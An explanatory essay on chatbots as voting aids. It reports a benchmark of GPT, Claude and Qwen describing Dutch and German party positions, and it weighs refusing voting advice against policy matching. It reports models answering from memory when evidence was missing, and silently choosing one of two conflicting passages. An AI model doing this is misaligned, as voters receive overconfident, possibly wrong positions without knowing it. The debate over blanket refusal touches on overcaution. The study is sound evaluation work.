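A model has to report a party's position correctly before it can match a voter with that party. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, tested this step by itself with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash. They took policy statements and the parties' own explanations from the 2025 election editions of StemWijzer and its German counterpart, Wahl-O-Mat, covering eight Dutch and seven German parties. The model received a question about one party's position on one statement, with a passage explaining that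 position, and answered in its own words.

The researchers then changed the passage in five ways and left everything else the same. Three smaller models graded each answer on whether it was faithful to the passage, avoided steering the reader, and matched its confidence to the evidence. The table gives the average German score.

| What the model had to read | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| A clear passage | 97 |
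| The clear passage among irrelevant ones | 96–98 |
| A passage giving a distant opponent's position as the party's own | 96–98 |
| No relevant passage | 86 |
| A vague passage | 85 |
| Two passages that contradict each other | 80 |

When the passage was clear, the models treated the parties almost equally, and scores for individual German parties ranged only from 94% to 99%. The gaps widened when the evidence was missing, vague or contradictory. The largest gap was for Die Linke, a left-wing party. When the relevant passage was missing, Qwen scored 28 percentage points lower on questions about Die Linke than on questions about the other parties. Averaged over the conditions, the gap between the best- and worst-treated party was 4.7 points for GPT, 8.3 for Claude and 11.9 for Qwen. The models and the conditions ranked in the same order in the Dutch results, but the gaps were smaller.

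Qwen's low score for Die Linke came largely from stating positions when it should have declined. Without a passage, GPT always declined. Claude and Qwen usually included a warning that the evidence was missing but then answered from their training. Those answers were right 93% of the time for Claude and 79% for Qwen. Peters and colleagues count them as failures, although a voter might welcome an answer that is probably right and carries a warning. Over the 38 statements in the German questionnaire, however, those rates would mean about three wrong positions per party for Claude and eight for Qwen. A few such errors can change which party comes first, and answers learned in training also go out of date when a party changes its position.

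Contradictory passages caused a less visible failure in the German test, where GPT and Qwen often based their answers on whichever passage came first and did not mention the conflict. The first passage usually contained the party's real position, so the user would often have got a correct but overconfident answer. This pattern did not appear in the Dutch test.

The models almost never praised or attacked a party, and their average score for avoiding steering was 98%. Their main lapse was to soften a party's language, especially that of Die Linke and the far-right AfD. GPT softened the language less when the researchers replaced party names with labels such as "Party A", which suggests that the names affected its wording. Softening can make a radical party seem closer to a moderate voter than it is. But the researchers' rewriting had made the passages longer and more intense, so a model that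 toned one down may have brought it closer to what the party wrote. The graders also agreed less about softening than about anything else in this category, and no human checked their verdicts.

These scores are probably higher than they would be in everyday use, because the models were given the evidence. Earlier studies that Peters and colleagues cite found that systems that looked up party positions, or were already in public use, departed from the official position in 25% to 54% of cases. The benchmark also covers only one party at a time, so a model could report every position correctly and still recommend the wrong party, as the Dutch chatbots may have done.

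### The case for refusing

The Dutch authority wants chatbots to stop giving voting advice. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, told voters that chatbots "consistently fail" as voting aids, according to the University of Amsterdam's own warning (2025). Van der Burgt, speaking to Euronews about the test, compared requests for voting advice to requests for help with improvised weapons, which chatbots already refuse.

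Poor accuracy is the most immediate reason for refusing, but also the most likely to disappear, since a future model might match voters as well as StemWijzer does. Two other reasons would remain. StemWijzer gives everybody the same statements, so critics can inspect them, whereas a chatbot can have a different private conversation with each voter. Chatbots also respond to hints about who is asking. In Törnberg and Schimmel's tests, one sentence about the user's politics changed models' answers substantially, so a chance remark could change a recommendation.

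The comparison with weapons is weak, because developers withhold bomb-making instructions on the grounds that the information itself is dangerous, whereas voters are entitled to know what parties propose. OpenAI regards a refusal to discuss a polarising topic as an agenda of its own, since silence supports the status quo, and Fisher and colleagues make nearly the same argument. Refusal would also be a greater loss to voters who find party programmes hard to read than to those who enjoy them.

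These objections to refusing to discuss politics are much weaker against a model that answers every question about the parties and declines only to say which one to vote for. OpenAI's rule for the question about presidents amounts to the same restraint, but its example is about which president the model likes, so it does not settle whether a model may tell a voter which party is closest to the voter's own views.

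Researchers told Euronews that giving voting advice might make chatbots "high-risk systems" under the EU's AI Act, whose rules for such systems were then due to apply from August 2026. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those intended to influence how people vote, but a developer could argue that a general-purpose chatbot isn't intended to do this. The Dutch government has so far relied on persuasion. In written answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the responsible minister said that the authority's report had partly prompted talks with chatbot providers about protecting elections and public debate.

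### The case for matching, and what a match leaves out

Supporters of matching can argue that it applies the voter's own criteria, as a laptop recommendation applies a buyer's budget and weight limit. Millions of people already use tools that do this. The Dutch authority doesn't object to them, and says in its press release in Security Management that StemWijzer and Kieskompas, unlike chatbots, don't give voting advice. That distinction is less clear than it sounds, since Utrecht University calls the result "advice" in a leaflet on how to use such tools.

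The same leaflet distinguishes "neutral" from "no opinion", and the choice between them can decide the result. A voter who sees good arguments on both sides should answer "neutral", which the tool counts as an opinion. A voter who knows nothing about the subject should choose "no opinion" or skip the statement, and the tool then ignores that statement.

Suppose a tool awards one point when voter and party give the same answer, half a point when only one of them is neutral, and nothing when they disagree. (This is a simplified rule, and real tools differ.)

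| Statement | Voter | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| 2 | Agree | Agree | Neutral |
| 3 | Neutral | Disagree | Neutral |
| 4 | Neutral | Agree | Neutral |

Party B wins by 88% to 75%. If the voter had skipped the last two statements instead of answering "neutral", Party A would win by 100% to 75%. In conversation, a remark like "I don't really mind about that one" could mean either. If a chatbot interprets the remark without asking, its interpretation can determine which party it recommends, and neither the chatbot nor the voter may notice.

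The weight given to each subject can also change the result, so a voter who cares twice as much about housing as about defence may get different advice from one who cares equally about both. A questionnaire can openly ask voters how much each subject matters to them, while a chatbot may infer it from how long they spent on each. Utrecht University also warns that "agree" can hide different reasons, and that these tools focus on where parties differ, so a voter doesn't learn which problems matter most to the country.

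Besides policy, people sensibly consider whether they trust a leader, whether a party has kept its promises, and which coalition it might join. A policy match leaves these out, and a high percentage can make that easy to forget.

Dividing the work can manage much of this. Schott and colleagues' laptop adviser used a separate program to rank the laptops and a language model to describe the results. A voting aid could do the same. A published formula would calculate the match, and the voter could change a weight and see whether the order of the parties changed. The chatbot would explain the statements, quote each party's position and ask what the voter meant by "I don't mind". If it couldn't find a position, it would have to say so and stop. GPT did this in the Polistemics test, while Claude and Qwen often went on to answer from memory.

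Such a tool would still depend on somebody's choice of statements. Peters and colleagues note that citizens, parties and researchers jointly prepare the data behind Wahl-O-Mat and StemWijzer. The parties can therefore object before the public sees the result, which they can't do when a chatbot makes up its own questions during a conversation.
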